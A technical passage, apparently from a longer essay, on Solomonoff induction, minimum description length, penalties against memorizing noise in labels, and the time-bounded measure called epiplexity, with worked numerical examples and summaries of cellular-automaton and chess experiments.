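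K(n) is at most about log n + 2 log log n, with logarithms to base 2. That comes to 17 bits for n = 1,000 and 29 bits for n = 1,000,000, plus a constant. The penalty grows very slowly with the length of the record, but it grows fast enough to give a finite sum. The shortest codes for the numbers can be read one after another without separators, and for any such code Kraft's inequality states that

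the sum of 2^−K(n) over all n is at most 1.

There is one departure for every n, and infinitely many of them still fit the data at any moment, but the total weight of all departures is at most a fixed multiple of the law's weight. This remains true if departures can switch to any new rule r, because the weights 2^−K(r) also have a finite sum.

After n successes in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n+2) that the next trial fails. Because these probabilities have no finite sum, the rule gives zero probability to the run continuing forever, however many successes a learner has seen. In Hutter's example, Laplace's rule gives zero probability to all ravens being black, no matter how many black ravens have been observed, whereas the probability under the Solomonoff mixture approaches 1.

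Some large numbers have short descriptions, so the penalty for a departure at those times is small. The mixture gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on an ordinary day with a number of about the same size. Similarly, a switch at observation 1,017 would probably take a few more bits to describe than one at observation 1,000, which is a round number. Hutter points out that people rarely know exactly when a sequence began, and that averaging over possible starting points smooths out these peaks.

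The upper half of his bound is less general. It limits the probability of a departure at n to at most about 2^(2Km − K(n)), where Km is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the observed sequence. For strict alternation, Km stays constant, so the probability of a departure is 2^−K(n) up to a constant factor. With 5% flips, Km grows by about 0.29 bits per observation and the upper bound soon exceeds 1, so any guarantee for noisy data has to come from a different result.

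### The total error

That guarantee is a bound on the sum of all errors. Let μ be the true distribution behind the data, and measure the error at each step by h, the sum over possible next symbols of (√predicted probability − √true probability)². If μ is computable, the expected total of h over an infinite sequence is at most

K(μ) × ln 2.

In the example, K(μ) is 50 bits, so the total is at most about 35. The 282 bits of noise do not enter the bound, because the mixture contains μ with weight 2^−50 and so always gives the data at least 2^−50 times the probability that μ gives them. Its code length for the data therefore never exceeds the true law's by more than 50 bits, however long the record becomes. Every bad prediction uses up part of this allowance, whether or not a memorizing hypothesis causes it. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, derive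 a limit on the number of bad predictions from a closely related bound. The same argument implies here that the predicted probability is off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, on average, in an infinite run.

A bound on the total does not show when the errors will occur, and it gives no guarantee about observation 1,001 in particular. Hutter gives a second bound for the errors still to come after n observations:

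(K(μ | past) + K(n)) × ln 2,

up to a constant, where K(μ | past) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when the past is available as an input. If the first 1,000 observations make the law easy to find, the first term is small and most of what remains is K(n), the price of a stopping time again. Hutter mentions that a different variant of complexity can reduce this term.

Stored data can even make the future easy to predict. In Hutter's example, a learner repeatedly sees the same image, which takes a million bits to describe. The first bound allows on the order of a million errors, but the second allows only a small, constant number after the learner has seen the image once, because the past data already contain those million bits.

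### Picking one hypothesis

Averaging over all hypotheses usually takes too much computation, so learners tend to pick one. In Bayesian terms, the minimum description length rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product of prior weight and likelihood. If the true distribution has prior weight w, the total squared error of the averaged predictions is at most ln(1/w). Poland and Hutter prove that predictions from the best single hypothesis also converge to the true probabilities, but their bound on the total error is proportional to 1/w. For a law that takes 50 bits to describe, w is 2^-50, so the first bound is about 35 and the second is on the order of 10^15.

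In their example of how bad this can get, the true sequence is all 1s. There are N equally weighted hypotheses. One is true, and each of the other N − 1 departs from it at a different time, predicting 1s before then and 0s forever after. For each possible next symbol, the learner looks for the highest-weighted hypothesis that fits the past followed by that symbol. At every step until time N, one hypothesis switches to 0, and it has the same weight as the true one, so the learner gives 0 and 1 equal probability. With N = 1,024, its total squared error is about 511. The mixture's is only about 1.3, because it averages over all the remaining hypotheses, and only one of them predicts a 0 at any given step.

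The equal weights cause the problem. If each departure's weight reflected the K(n) bits needed to specify its switching time n, as in Solomonoff's prior, the true hypothesis would outweigh nearly all of them from the start. A mixture can tolerate a badly chosen prior, but a learner that picks one hypothesis relies on the prior to rule out the departures. Poland and Hutter also prove that their bound cannot be improved in general, even for a class containing only biased coins. For the coins, however, the error shrinks steadily over time, and they consider it tolerable in practice.

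Picking the single shortest deterministic program works even less well for noisy data. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines the predicted probability of a symbol by how much longer the shortest program must be to print that symbol as well. Program lengths are whole numbers, so this probability can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and can never settle at the 0.95 needed in the running example. Hutter proves that such predictions can fail to converge when the data contain noise, though he does not suggest that they fail on sequences met in practice.

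### Doubts about simplicity and the choice of machine

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, questions whether the preference for short programs explains the method's success. The same class of predictors results from using a biased coin to supply the program bits, so that length alone no longer determines a program's weight, or from a mixture with any computable positive weights. The convergence guarantee requires only that, for each computable distribution, the mixture always gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives them. Sterkenburg sees no clear role for Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, beyond this requirement.

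The stopping-time penalty partly supports his view. There are infinitely many possible stopping times, and any weights with a finite sum must be small for nearly all late ones. The protection against late departures therefore follows from the rules of probability, and simplicity determines only which stopping times get a small penalty.

His other objection is more damaging to the numbers in the table. For a given sequence, the difference in K between two machines can be arbitrarily large. One could build a universal machine on which the single bit 1 means "alternate with 5% flips up to observation 1,000, then print only 0s", and every ordinary program starts with an extra 0. On this machine the departure takes 1 bit and the law takes 51, so after 1,000 observations the departure leads by 50 bits. The departure would probably fail at observation 1,002, where the law predicts a 1, but another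 machine could favor a later switch. Such a change of machine would reverse a margin of 15 bits but not one of 668 bits.

Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He recommends putting existing scientific knowledge before the data, because the longer sequence makes the choice among reasonable machines matter less. Sterkenburg replies that the theory doesn't single out any machine as reasonable, because the guarantee holds equally for all of them. Predictors based on different machines are not guaranteed to converge to the same predictions on every sequence.

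No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that it never learns, by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Every practical approximation therefore lacks the ideal method's guarantee of learning every computable sequence. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on some chosen machine. He concludes that asking what a particular learner assumes about its data is more useful. For memorization, this means asking how strongly the learner's own preferences, rather than an ideal prior, penalize abandoning a rule.

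### When the split is needed

For prediction alone, a Solomonoff learner can ignore the split between law and noise, because the error bound holds for the whole mixture, whichever form of the mixture is used and however the stored bits are assigned. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) take the view that, from a purely practical standpoint, only the predictions matter, not the models.

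Separating the law from the flips becomes necessary once somebody has to choose one model or read what it contains. The shortest program for the 1,000 observations does not mark where the law ends and the flips begin. In the full mixture, the law would appear as the beginning that many programs share, while the bits for the flips would vary between programs, but this comparison is impossible with a single program. Even the shared beginning is ambiguous, because it could be just the universal machine from Bloem and colleagues' objection to sophistication.

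Most practical learners are in this position. Poland and Hutter describe fitting a neural network with a penalty against overfitting as an approximate search for the best single hypothesis. Such a learner doesn't keep many alternatives whose combined weight could outweigh a bad choice, and its margin against a well-compressed memorizer may be only the 10 to 20 bits needed to specify the stopping time. One response is to penalize memorizing hypotheses by more than their length, which requires a way to tell which of their bits are memorized.

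## Should memorizing hypotheses be penalized more heavily?

A learner doesn't have to locate the memorized bits in order to penalize them. It can charge more for every bit of a model than for a bit of noise, and minimize

c·L(H) + L(D|H), with c greater than 1,

instead of the ordinary total. In Bayesian terms, this lowers the prior weight of a hypothesis from 2^−L(H) to 2^−c·L(H).

In the record of 1,000 observations, the 50-bit law with its 282 bits of noise and the 332-bit version that stores the flips both score 332 at c = 1. At c = 2, the law scores 382 and the version that stores the flips scores 664. With any c above 1, a model bit that removes only one bit of noise raises the score, so a value barely above 1 has the same effect here as Kolmogorov's rule of choosing the simplest sufficient statistic.

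The multiplier does less against hypotheses that abandon the law. One that follows the law up to observation 1,000 and then prints only 0s doesn't need to store any flips, so at c = 2 its disadvantage rises only from 15 bits to 30. Making c very large doesn't help either, because above about 14 the fair coin beats the law. The fair coin needs almost no model bits, and the multiplier doesn't apply to its 1,000 bits of noise.

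### The multiplier in statistics

Statisticians have used such multipliers for a different purpose, to guarantee that the selected hypothesis converges to the truth. *Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models* (2024) sets the multiplier above 1 because Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover's standard method of proof gives no good bound on the error when the multiplier is exactly 1.

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states the condition that Barron and Cover used in 1991 to guarantee convergence. The prior must give enough weight to hypotheses near the truth, and the sum of the weights must stay finite when each is raised to some power below 1. Raising a small weight to such a power makes it larger, so some priors fail the second requirement. Multiplying the code length L(H) by any c above 1 satisfies it, because the weights are then 2^−c·L(H), and raising them to the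 power 1/c gives 2^−L(H), which sums to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Such a multiplier isn't essential, though, since the same paper reports a later result that guarantees convergence under a weaker condition.

Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, proves a general theorem from which one can work out what the multiplier costs. Suppose the data are n independent draws and the true hypothesis H is among the candidates. For c of 2 or more, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis, in the same measure h as in the bound for Solomonoff induction, is at most

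c × L(H) × ln 2 / n.

For a 300-bit hypothesis, 10,000 observations and c = 2, the bound is about 0.04. When c is between 1 and 2, the factor c in the bound becomes c/(c−1), which grows without limit as c approaches 1. The bound is proportional to L(H), whereas Poland and Hutter's bound on the total error of ordinary MDL is proportional to 2^L(H). With a fixed multiplier, the error also shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

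### A universal predictor as the hypothesis

When the data form a sequence, a learner can evade the heavier charge by choosing a universal predictor as its hypothesis. This is a short program that carries out Solomonoff induction, with the ordinary weights, within a time limit. Suppose it takes u bits. Its code length for the data is at most about L(H) + L(D|H) for any H that runs within the limit, so its score is at most

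c·u + L(H) + L(D|H).

The multiplier c applies only to the universal predictor's u bits. Everything the predictor learns from the data, including the law, counts as noise bits, which are not multiplied. The predictor's score is therefore lower than H's whenever L(H) exceeds u·c/(c−1). If u is 1,000 bits and c is 2, the predictor is preferred to every law longer than about 2,000 bits, and a larger c lowers this threshold towards 1,000.

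For the two-million-bit video game recording, half program and half players' moves, the intended split scores three million at c = 2, while the universal predictor scores about 2,002,000. The heavier penalty therefore selects the predictor, which contains nothing about the game and applies the ordinary penalty internally. The 50-bit law avoids being replaced in this way only because it is shorter than the predictor.

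### Labels with separate randomness

The objection may fail if the learner labels inputs one at a time. Suppose the inputs are photographs and each label records whether a person said the photograph shows a dog. A hypothesis is then a program that takes one photograph and gives the probability of each label. L(D|H) is the sum of the labels' code lengths. The program does not share random bits between photographs.

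A universal predictor uses earlier items to predict later ones. If photographs and their labels form one long sequence, it can learn the labeler's habits, including mistakes, from the first few thousand labels and apply them to the rest. A program that receives only a single photograph at a time can't do this. It can average over all possible labeling rules, but it must give those rules the same weights for the last photograph as for the first. This limitation no longer applies if the inputs themselves contain earlier labels.

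The claim that the barrier stops every version of the universal predictor is a conjecture based on comparing a few candidate hypotheses, and a cleverer construction might get around the barrier. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove an error bound for labeling, but only for noiseless labels. Their learner picks the simplest labeling of all the inputs that agrees with every label it has been given. If it is given the labels of a small, randomly chosen part of a large and simple set of inputs, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly twice the complexity of the correct labeling divided by the number of labels given. For a 300-bit rule and 10,000 labels, the bound is about 6%. Because the learner must match every label it is given, it would also reproduce any incorrect ones. Lattimore and Hutter expect a similar approach to work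 for noisy labels but leave the proof as an open problem.

### Ten thousand labels

An example with assumed numbers illustrates what a heavier penalty could achieve if the conjecture holds. A labeler gives 10,000 photographs one label each, and 5% of the labels are wrong. A 300-bit rule gives the correct labels. The mistakes are systematic, for example because the labeler takes certain wolves for dogs, and another 500 bits specify where they occur. Without those 500 bits, the rule leaves an average of 0.286 bits of noise per label.

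| Hypothesis | L(H), bits | L(D\|H), bits | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 10 | Score at c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | near 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rule with 5% noise | 300 | 2,864 | 3,164 | 5,864 | 11,864 |
| Rule plus systematic mistakes | 800 | 0 | 800 | 8,000 | 24,000 |

At c = 1, the learner adds the mistakes to its model once the 500 bits needed to encode them save more than 500 bits of noise, which happens at about 1,750 labels. With 10,000 labels, it chooses the plain rule only if c is between about 5.7 and 23.8. These limits are the noise bits saved per model bit. Encoding the mistakes takes 500 model bits and saves 2,864 noise bits, or 5.7 per model bit, while the rule takes 300 model bits and saves 7,136 noise bits, or 23.8 per model bit.

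If the mistakes were random, the learner would have to list them individually. The list would take about 2,858 bits and save about 2,864, so a small increase in the penalty, to a multiplier of 1.01, would stop the learner from storing it. Only a large increase would stop it from learning a regular pattern of mistakes. Such a pattern is lawful structure in the labels, even though the labels weren't meant to convey it.

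Both limits rise in proportion to the number of labels. At 100,000 labels the range is 57 to 238, which doesn't overlap with the earlier one, so no fixed c works for both amounts of data. Dividing the whole score by c shows that a learner with m labels and multiplier c makes the same choice as an ordinary MDL learner whose noise term is that of only m/c labels. The plain rule wins as long as m/c stays between about 420 and 1,750, so c must grow with m, which in effect gives up the benefit of additional data.

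Increasing c in proportion to the data also removes the guarantee derived from Zhang's theorem, because the bound c × L(H) × ln 2 / n then does not shrink as n grows. A better theorem could not help, because the hypothesis that includes the labeler's mistakes predicts the labels best. Any method that is certain to find the best predictor of the labels must eventually learn those mistakes, which matters if the labels are human judgments about what is good.

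The range for c can also be very narrow or empty. If only one label in ten is "dog", a learner that knows just this frequency needs only 4,690 bits of noise. The rule then saves only 6.1 bits per model bit, so c has to lie between 5.7 and 6.1. In the original example, with equal numbers of both labels, the range is empty if fewer than about 120 bits specify the mistakes, because every c that admits the rule then also admits the mistakes.

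A larger c also magnifies the effect of an arbitrary choice, the code used to describe the hypothesis. If an inefficient language needs 900 bits for the 300-bit rule, the rule still scores much better than coin flips at c = 1, but at c = 10 its score is 11,864, which is worse than that of coin flips. Even at c = 1, according to *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, successively shorter codes are guaranteed to fit better only if each model has its shortest possible description.

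### Real exceptions

Rules often have exceptions that a learner should keep. Suppose that on another 0.5% of the photographs the plain rule is wrong and the labeler is right, perhaps because of an unusual breed, and that 40 bits describe these cases. Learning them reduces the noise by about 209 bits, or 5.2 bits per model bit. Learning the mistakes reduces it by more per model bit, so any multiplier high enough to exclude the mistakes also discards the exceptions as noise.

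No value of c makes the learner select the rule with its exceptions but without the mistakes. In a comparison of all four combinations of rule, exceptions and mistakes, the learner switches directly from the plain rule to the hypothesis with both the exceptions and the mistakes when c falls just below 5.7. The score depends only on how many labels a pattern affects and how briefly it can be described, and a common misconception can affect more labels and have a shorter description than a rare but real exception.

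### Length caps and bends in the curve

Unlike a multiplier, a hard cap on L(H) doesn't need to be adjusted as data accumulate. A cap between 300 and 799 bits keeps the learner from adopting the full pattern of mistakes, however many labels it has. A cap can also select hypotheses that no multiplier would. If the mistakes took only 100 bits to specify, a cap of 350 bits would still exclude the full pattern. It would also leave room for the 40-bit exceptions, provided the learner could not use those bits for an equally useful fragment of the mistakes.

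Setting a cap requires knowing roughly how long the rule is. With a cap of 299 bits, the learner loses the rule and must use something cruder. If the cap is too large, the learner uses the spare bits to store noise. In the record of 1,000 observations, a cap of 100 bits leaves 50 bits beyond the law, and storing flips in them reduces the remaining noise from 282 bits to 232. A multiplier just above 1 would prevent this, so the cap and the multiplier work better together. For sequences, any cap longer than the universal predictor allows that predictor.

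One could plot the noise that remains at each model length, as the structure function does, and stop where the curve bends, instead of fixing a cap beforehand. In the labeling example, the noise drops by 7,136 bits at a model length of 300 and by 2,864 at a length of 800, and the drops stay at these lengths as labels accumulate. The larger drop comes from the rule here, but if only one label in ten is "dog", the rule removes just 1,826 bits and the larger drop comes from the mistakes. The bend is also hard to find in practice, since the curve may flatten only because an incomplete search has stopped finding better models.

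### When every model is wrong

In the cases so far, one of the available hypotheses has described the noise correctly. If none does, ordinary MDL can keep memorizing no matter how much data it receives. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford) constructs such a case with classifiers, functions that assign one of two labels to each input. One good classifier is wrong at random on, say, 20% of the examples. Infinitely many bad classifiers are right on every easy example and guess on every hard one.

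In a long enough list of bad classifiers, one will have labeled every hard example so far correctly by chance. Specifying which one takes about one bit per hard example, which amounts to storing those labels. If slightly under 72% of the examples are hard, this takes fewer bits than encoding the good classifier's errors, which requires 0.722 bits per example. MDL therefore picks the lucky classifier, whose error rate on new examples is about 36%, and the same happens with every larger sample. Bayesian averaging over the classifiers can do equally badly. This happens because the noise model assumes that each classifier errs equally often on all inputs.

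A multiplier of 2 reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. By the same counting argument, the learner can still choose a classifier that guessed only about 70% of the hard examples right, and that classifier's error rate on new examples can be nearly 25%. Grünwald and Langford prove that a different learner, which minimizes an upper limit on the true error rate, does converge to the best classifier. This limit is usually the observed error rate plus a term that grows with the square root of L(H)/m. In the dog example, a learner with this heavier penalty absorbs the systematic mistakes at about 16,000 labels instead of 1,750.

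Tempered Bayesian inference weakens the evidence instead of strengthening the prior. It raises the likelihood to a power η below 1, so a hypothesis's score becomes L(H) + η·L(D|H). When picking a single hypothesis, this is equivalent to multiplying L(H) by 1/η. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) proposes Safe Bayes, which learns η from the data. It tries several values and keeps the one for which hypotheses drawn from the posterior would have best predicted each successive observation.

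In the paper's experiments, the available models assumed equal noise everywhere, while the actual noise varied from point to point. Ordinary Bayesian inference favored increasingly complex models as the sample grew. Safe Bayes tended to choose a small η in such cases, with what the paper calls "quite encouraging" results. But a small η slows learning, since at η = 0.1 ten observations count as one, and choosing η requires repeating the inference for each candidate value. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) examines several rival ways of setting η.

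Safe Bayes would not keep the labeler's systematic mistakes out of the model. It chooses η by how well the hypotheses predict the data, and the 800-bit hypothesis predicts every label, including the mistaken ones. Once the learner has found that hypothesis, its record of predictions gives no reason to choose a smaller η.

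## What counts as structure for a learner with limited computing power?

Kolmogorov's split doesn't limit how long a model may run before it halts. A short program therefore counts as a good explanation even if no computer could find it or finish running it, which leads to odd classifications of both noise and structure.

### Short programs that are no use

Suppose the record of alternating observations grows to a million entries, and a pseudorandom generator determines which 5% are flipped. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 128 bits, the law, the generator and the seed together describe the entire record in perhaps a few thousand bits. But a learner without the seed might have to try up to 2^128 possibilities to find it. For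 this learner the flips remain noise, which takes 0.286 bits per observation to encode, or about 286,000 bits in total.

A measure that assumes unlimited computation can also miss structure. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can generate them by checking every possible string and keeping those that pass. The collection therefore has almost no structure by this measure, although a mathematician needs a great deal of knowledge to predict which statements are theorems. Similarly, the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its trained network takes up megabytes even though the rules of chess and the training procedure are short.

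In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a measure of complexity based on description length should also account for running time. A program of about log t bits can compute the state of a simple system after t steps, because it needs little more than the number t, but its running time grows with t. Excluding slow programs can make the shortest remaining description much longer as t increases.

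Sophistication still fails for every string if we replace K(x) in its definition with the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit. It fails because a universal interpreter with a time limit still qualifies as a model, as in Bloem and colleagues' objection. The interpreter's limit no longer needs to be as large as Ackermann's function, since the realistic limit is enough.

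### A two-part code with a time limit

Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues proposed a different definition in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It applies to a random variable X whose values are strings of n bits. In machine learning, X usually stands for a whole dataset. A program P is admissible if, within T(n) steps, it can calculate the probability P(x) of any given string x, and can also draw a random string from the same distribution. Let P* be the admissible program that minimizes

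|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over draws of X. Ties go to the shortest program. The two parts of the minimum are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity of X, and H_T is its time-bounded entropy. If the law takes 50 bits, as before, then 1,000 observations that alternate with 5% random flips have 50 bits of epiplexity and about 286 bits of time-bounded entropy. A string of n coin tosses has almost no epiplexity and n bits of time-bounded entropy. A strictly alternating string has almost none of either.

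Because the code length is averaged over draws, storing one record's flips adds program bits without helping to encode the next record. The definition therefore excludes this kind of memorization without needing a tolerance or a multiplier. If X is a single fixed record, the law and the version with stored flips tie at 332 bits again, and the tie-breaking rule selects the law. But anything that stays the same in every draw counts as structure if storing it saves bits, even an arbitrary list of telephone numbers.

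The interpreter trick also becomes harder because the program has to calculate probabilities. An interpreter can easily produce a sample from coin tosses, but the probability that it prints x is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that lead to x, and computing that sum directly takes exponentially many steps.

A longer time limit cannot increase the sum S_T + H_T, because every program allowed under the shorter limit is still allowed. It can, however, move bits from either term to the other.

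### What cryptography implies

For a pseudorandom generator that stretches a k-bit seed to n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that under any polynomial time limit

H_T ≥ n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε.

Here c is a constant, and ε is the largest advantage that an efficient test can have in distinguishing the output from coin tosses. Shannon entropy is the shortest average code length when computing time doesn't matter. If a generator turns 1,000 bits into a million, the output has a Shannon entropy of only 1,000 bits but a time-bounded entropy within about two bits of a million, as long as ε is far below one in a million.

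The proof relies on the scarcity of short codes: a model can save at least t bits on at most a fraction 2^−t of all strings. If it did noticeably better on the generator's output, it would give an efficient test for telling that output from random strings, and by assumption no such test exists. The chance of saving at least t bits on the output is therefore at most 2^−t + ε, and summing over t bounds the average saving by 1 + nε bits. The total S_T + H_T can't exceed n by more than a constant, because a short program for coin tosses is always admissible. Since H_T makes up nearly all of this total, almost nothing remains for S_T.

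Proving that any data have high epiplexity is harder. The paper's construction fixes a secret key of m bits. Each draw of X consists of a random input and a pseudorandom function's output for that input, computed with the key. A program that contains the key predicts the output exactly, but an efficient learner without the key cannot tell the output from random bits. Any one short program can predict the output for at most a tiny fraction of the possible keys, and there are few short programs. So for at least one key, no program of up to about log m bits can predict the output, which means there are variables whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n.

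This bound is weak. For a string of a million bits, log n is about 20, whereas the trained networks that motivated the theory contain megabytes or more. The same counting would give much faster growth under the stronger assumption that ε shrinks exponentially with the length of the key. The example is also an odd case of structure, since the extra bits in the model are an arbitrary key and not a law in the ordinary sense.

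Both theorems assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on more than a negligible fraction of inputs. Cryptographers know how to build pseudorandom generators from any one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle P versus NP. If they don't exist, neither do pseudorandom generators, so the first theorem would apply to nothing and the proof of the second would fail. The definition of epiplexity doesn't need the assumption.

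### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbors, which allows 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. They estimated epiplexity from the course of training, reasoning that a sustained fall in a network's error means it is absorbing structure.

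| Rule | Behavior | Network's error in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | hardly falls | maximal | near zero |
| 54 | complex, partly predictable | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

All three rules are equally short, and a program for one needs only a small change to run another. The differences in the table reflect how hard it is for the networks to predict the result of many steps at once.

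This experiment measures structure for learners that can only reach the programs gradient training finds. Computing time isn't really the limit, because an ordinary program can apply rule 30 to 64 cells 48 times with 3,072 cell updates, far less work than even a small transformer needs for one prediction. Such a program is short, fits within the time limit and makes no errors. Under the definition as stated, all three rules therefore have a small epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy, given the starting row. The paper allows the class of programs to be restricted to those that training can find. According to the paper, using a fixed architecture should cause only minor errors in most cases, but for rule 30 the error is as large as the quantity itself.

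### Working backwards

A novelist can choose the murderer and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues take this comparison from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and base two experiments on it, in which predicting the data requires a skill that generating them doesn't.

The harder experiment used four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden from the network, for h from 0 to 5. The networks' error eventually fell to h bits, the lowest value possible when 2^h starting rows are equally likely. The training needed to reach that error grew exponentially with h. This fits a strategy of trying every possible starting row and dropping those that conflict with the cells seen so far. Estimated epiplexity rose with h, although the program that generates the data only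 runs the rule forwards and deletes a few cells.

In the easier experiment, a random table gave the probabilities of moving between eight symbols. Networks saw all, part or none of the table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from it. Those that saw the full table only had to look up probabilities, and those that saw none of it only had to estimate them from the sequence. Networks that saw part of the table had to do both. They first learned to use the table and later learned to estimate the missing entries, and their epiplexity was higher than that of the other two groups.

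The order of the data can have a similar effect. Without a time limit, describing x and then y takes as many bits as describing y and then x, up to small terms. But if f is a one-way function that rearranges the n-bit strings, an efficient learner can predict f(x) from x but can't recover x from f(x). The paper proves that the total time-bounded entropy of the two orders then differs by more than any fixed multiple of log n.

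For a natural example, the researchers trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data listed the moves of a game followed by the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer how the game might have reached it. Putting the position first led to higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With very little computing power the difference vanished, presumably because the networks had learned only surface statistics that the two versions share.

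After further training on 50,000 examples, the two kinds of network solved chess puzzles about equally well. The kind whose training data put positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The researchers attribute this to a richer internal picture of the board. But the judging task also gave a position first, in the same notation, and then asked for a judgment, so some of the advantage could come from the matching format.

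### When the larger model replaces the law

In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, simple rules produce recognizable objects such as gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. An observer with enough time can predict a distant state by applying the rules repeatedly. One with less time can do fairly well by learning which objects exist, how fast they move and what happens when they collide, but this catalog takes more bits to write down than the rules. Finzi and colleagues base a definition of emergence on such cases. It requires that two observers, one with less time than the other, find the same amount of structure in a single step, but that over many steps the one with less time needs a larger model, by a margin that keeps growing with the number of steps. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

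They tested the idea with rule 54, whose patterns also include gliders. Some networks had to predict the row after 64 steps directly. Others also wrote out intermediate rows, and the researchers counted the bits and time these rows required. Writing out one, three or seven intermediate rows gave no advantage. Writing out a row every four steps helped only above a certain computing budget. Below that threshold, the direct networks had the shorter two-part code, and their epiplexity rose as they apparently learned more of the objects and collisions. Above it, the step-by-step networks did better, and the total code length and epiplexity both dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly.

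A learner with limited computing power may therefore need a model larger than the true law. With more computing power, the learner first found structure in some of what had looked like noise, then replaced much of that structure with a short rule. The size of a learned model is poor evidence of memorization, because a catalog of gliders is neither stored data nor the rule that generated them, and it would predict rows the learner has never seen.

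The sudden drop is probably uncommon. For photographs or text, the corresponding short program might be a simulation of physics from which everything else follows, and no one could run it. Finzi and colleagues expect that, at realistic budgets, more computing power usually reveals more structure in natural data.

### Can one efficient method learn every source?

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, prove that Solomonoff induction has an efficient counterpart if an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. The approximation may fall anywhere from K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity without a time limit, to slightly above the time-bounded value.

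Under this assumption, a single randomized algorithm can predict the output of every efficient random source. If a program of s bits produces the sequence, the algorithm needs a total number of rounds proportional to

s / (ε²δ).

In a randomly chosen round, the algorithm's prediction is then within ε of the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. Distance here means the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both at 0.1, the number of rounds is a constant times one million. The algorithm treats the earlier part of the sequence as advice and the later part as context. It continues the context the way short, fast programs with access to the advice would.

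The running time is polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ), where t is the source's own running time. When the failure rate δ is one in ten, the second term is already t^10. The theorem therefore shows only what is possible in principle, even if its assumption holds.

The assumption would follow if NP were easy on average, meaning that problems whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve in typical cases. If one-way functions exist, the assumption is false. An algorithm that approximated time-bounded complexity would give a low value for the output of a pseudorandom generator and a high one for coin tosses, so it could tell them apart. Hirahara and Nanashima recount earlier work showing that efficient inference for most sources, as opposed to all, is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

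The assumption behind the epiplexity theorems thus rules out an efficient method that learns every source. If such a method existed, it could serve as the short universal predictor that undermines a heavier penalty on model bits, and could keep epiplexity small in the same way. The 2025 theorem doesn't quite establish this, because its algorithm is slow and produces samples, while the definition of epiplexity requires probabilities.

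### Can a training program stand in for the trained network?

The same difficulty arises with ordinary neural networks, even without a universal method. Since X is a whole dataset, an admissible program could start with an untrained network and go through the items in turn, predicting each one before training on it. This program is short because it contains the training procedure but no trained weights, so the epiplexity would be small however much the network learned.

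The program without trained weights predicts poorly at first. A program that stores the trained network avoids these losses but needs bits for the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives two ways to estimate how many. Under the simpler one, the formulas imply that the two programs have equal total length when computing power is plentiful, and the tie-breaking rule then selects the program without trained weights. The other estimate is usually several times smaller, and it makes the program that stores the network shorter in total. Whether epiplexity captures what a network has learned therefore depends on how compactly one can encode the weights. Bloem and colleagues' doubt about an objective measure of structure still applies when two programs of very different sizes have nearly equal totals.

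### Tests and rival definitions in 2026

Finzi and colleagues suggest that data with more epiplexity give a network more parts it can reuse on new tasks, though they stress that the measure doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the original paper, call this link "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained one network on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between estimated epiplexity and average accuracy on tasks the networks hadn't trained for, but five points are few for such a claim. When they chose training text by its expected gain in epiplexity, average accuracy was higher than with the best rival method by 0.1 percentage points for a small network and 0.5 for a larger one.

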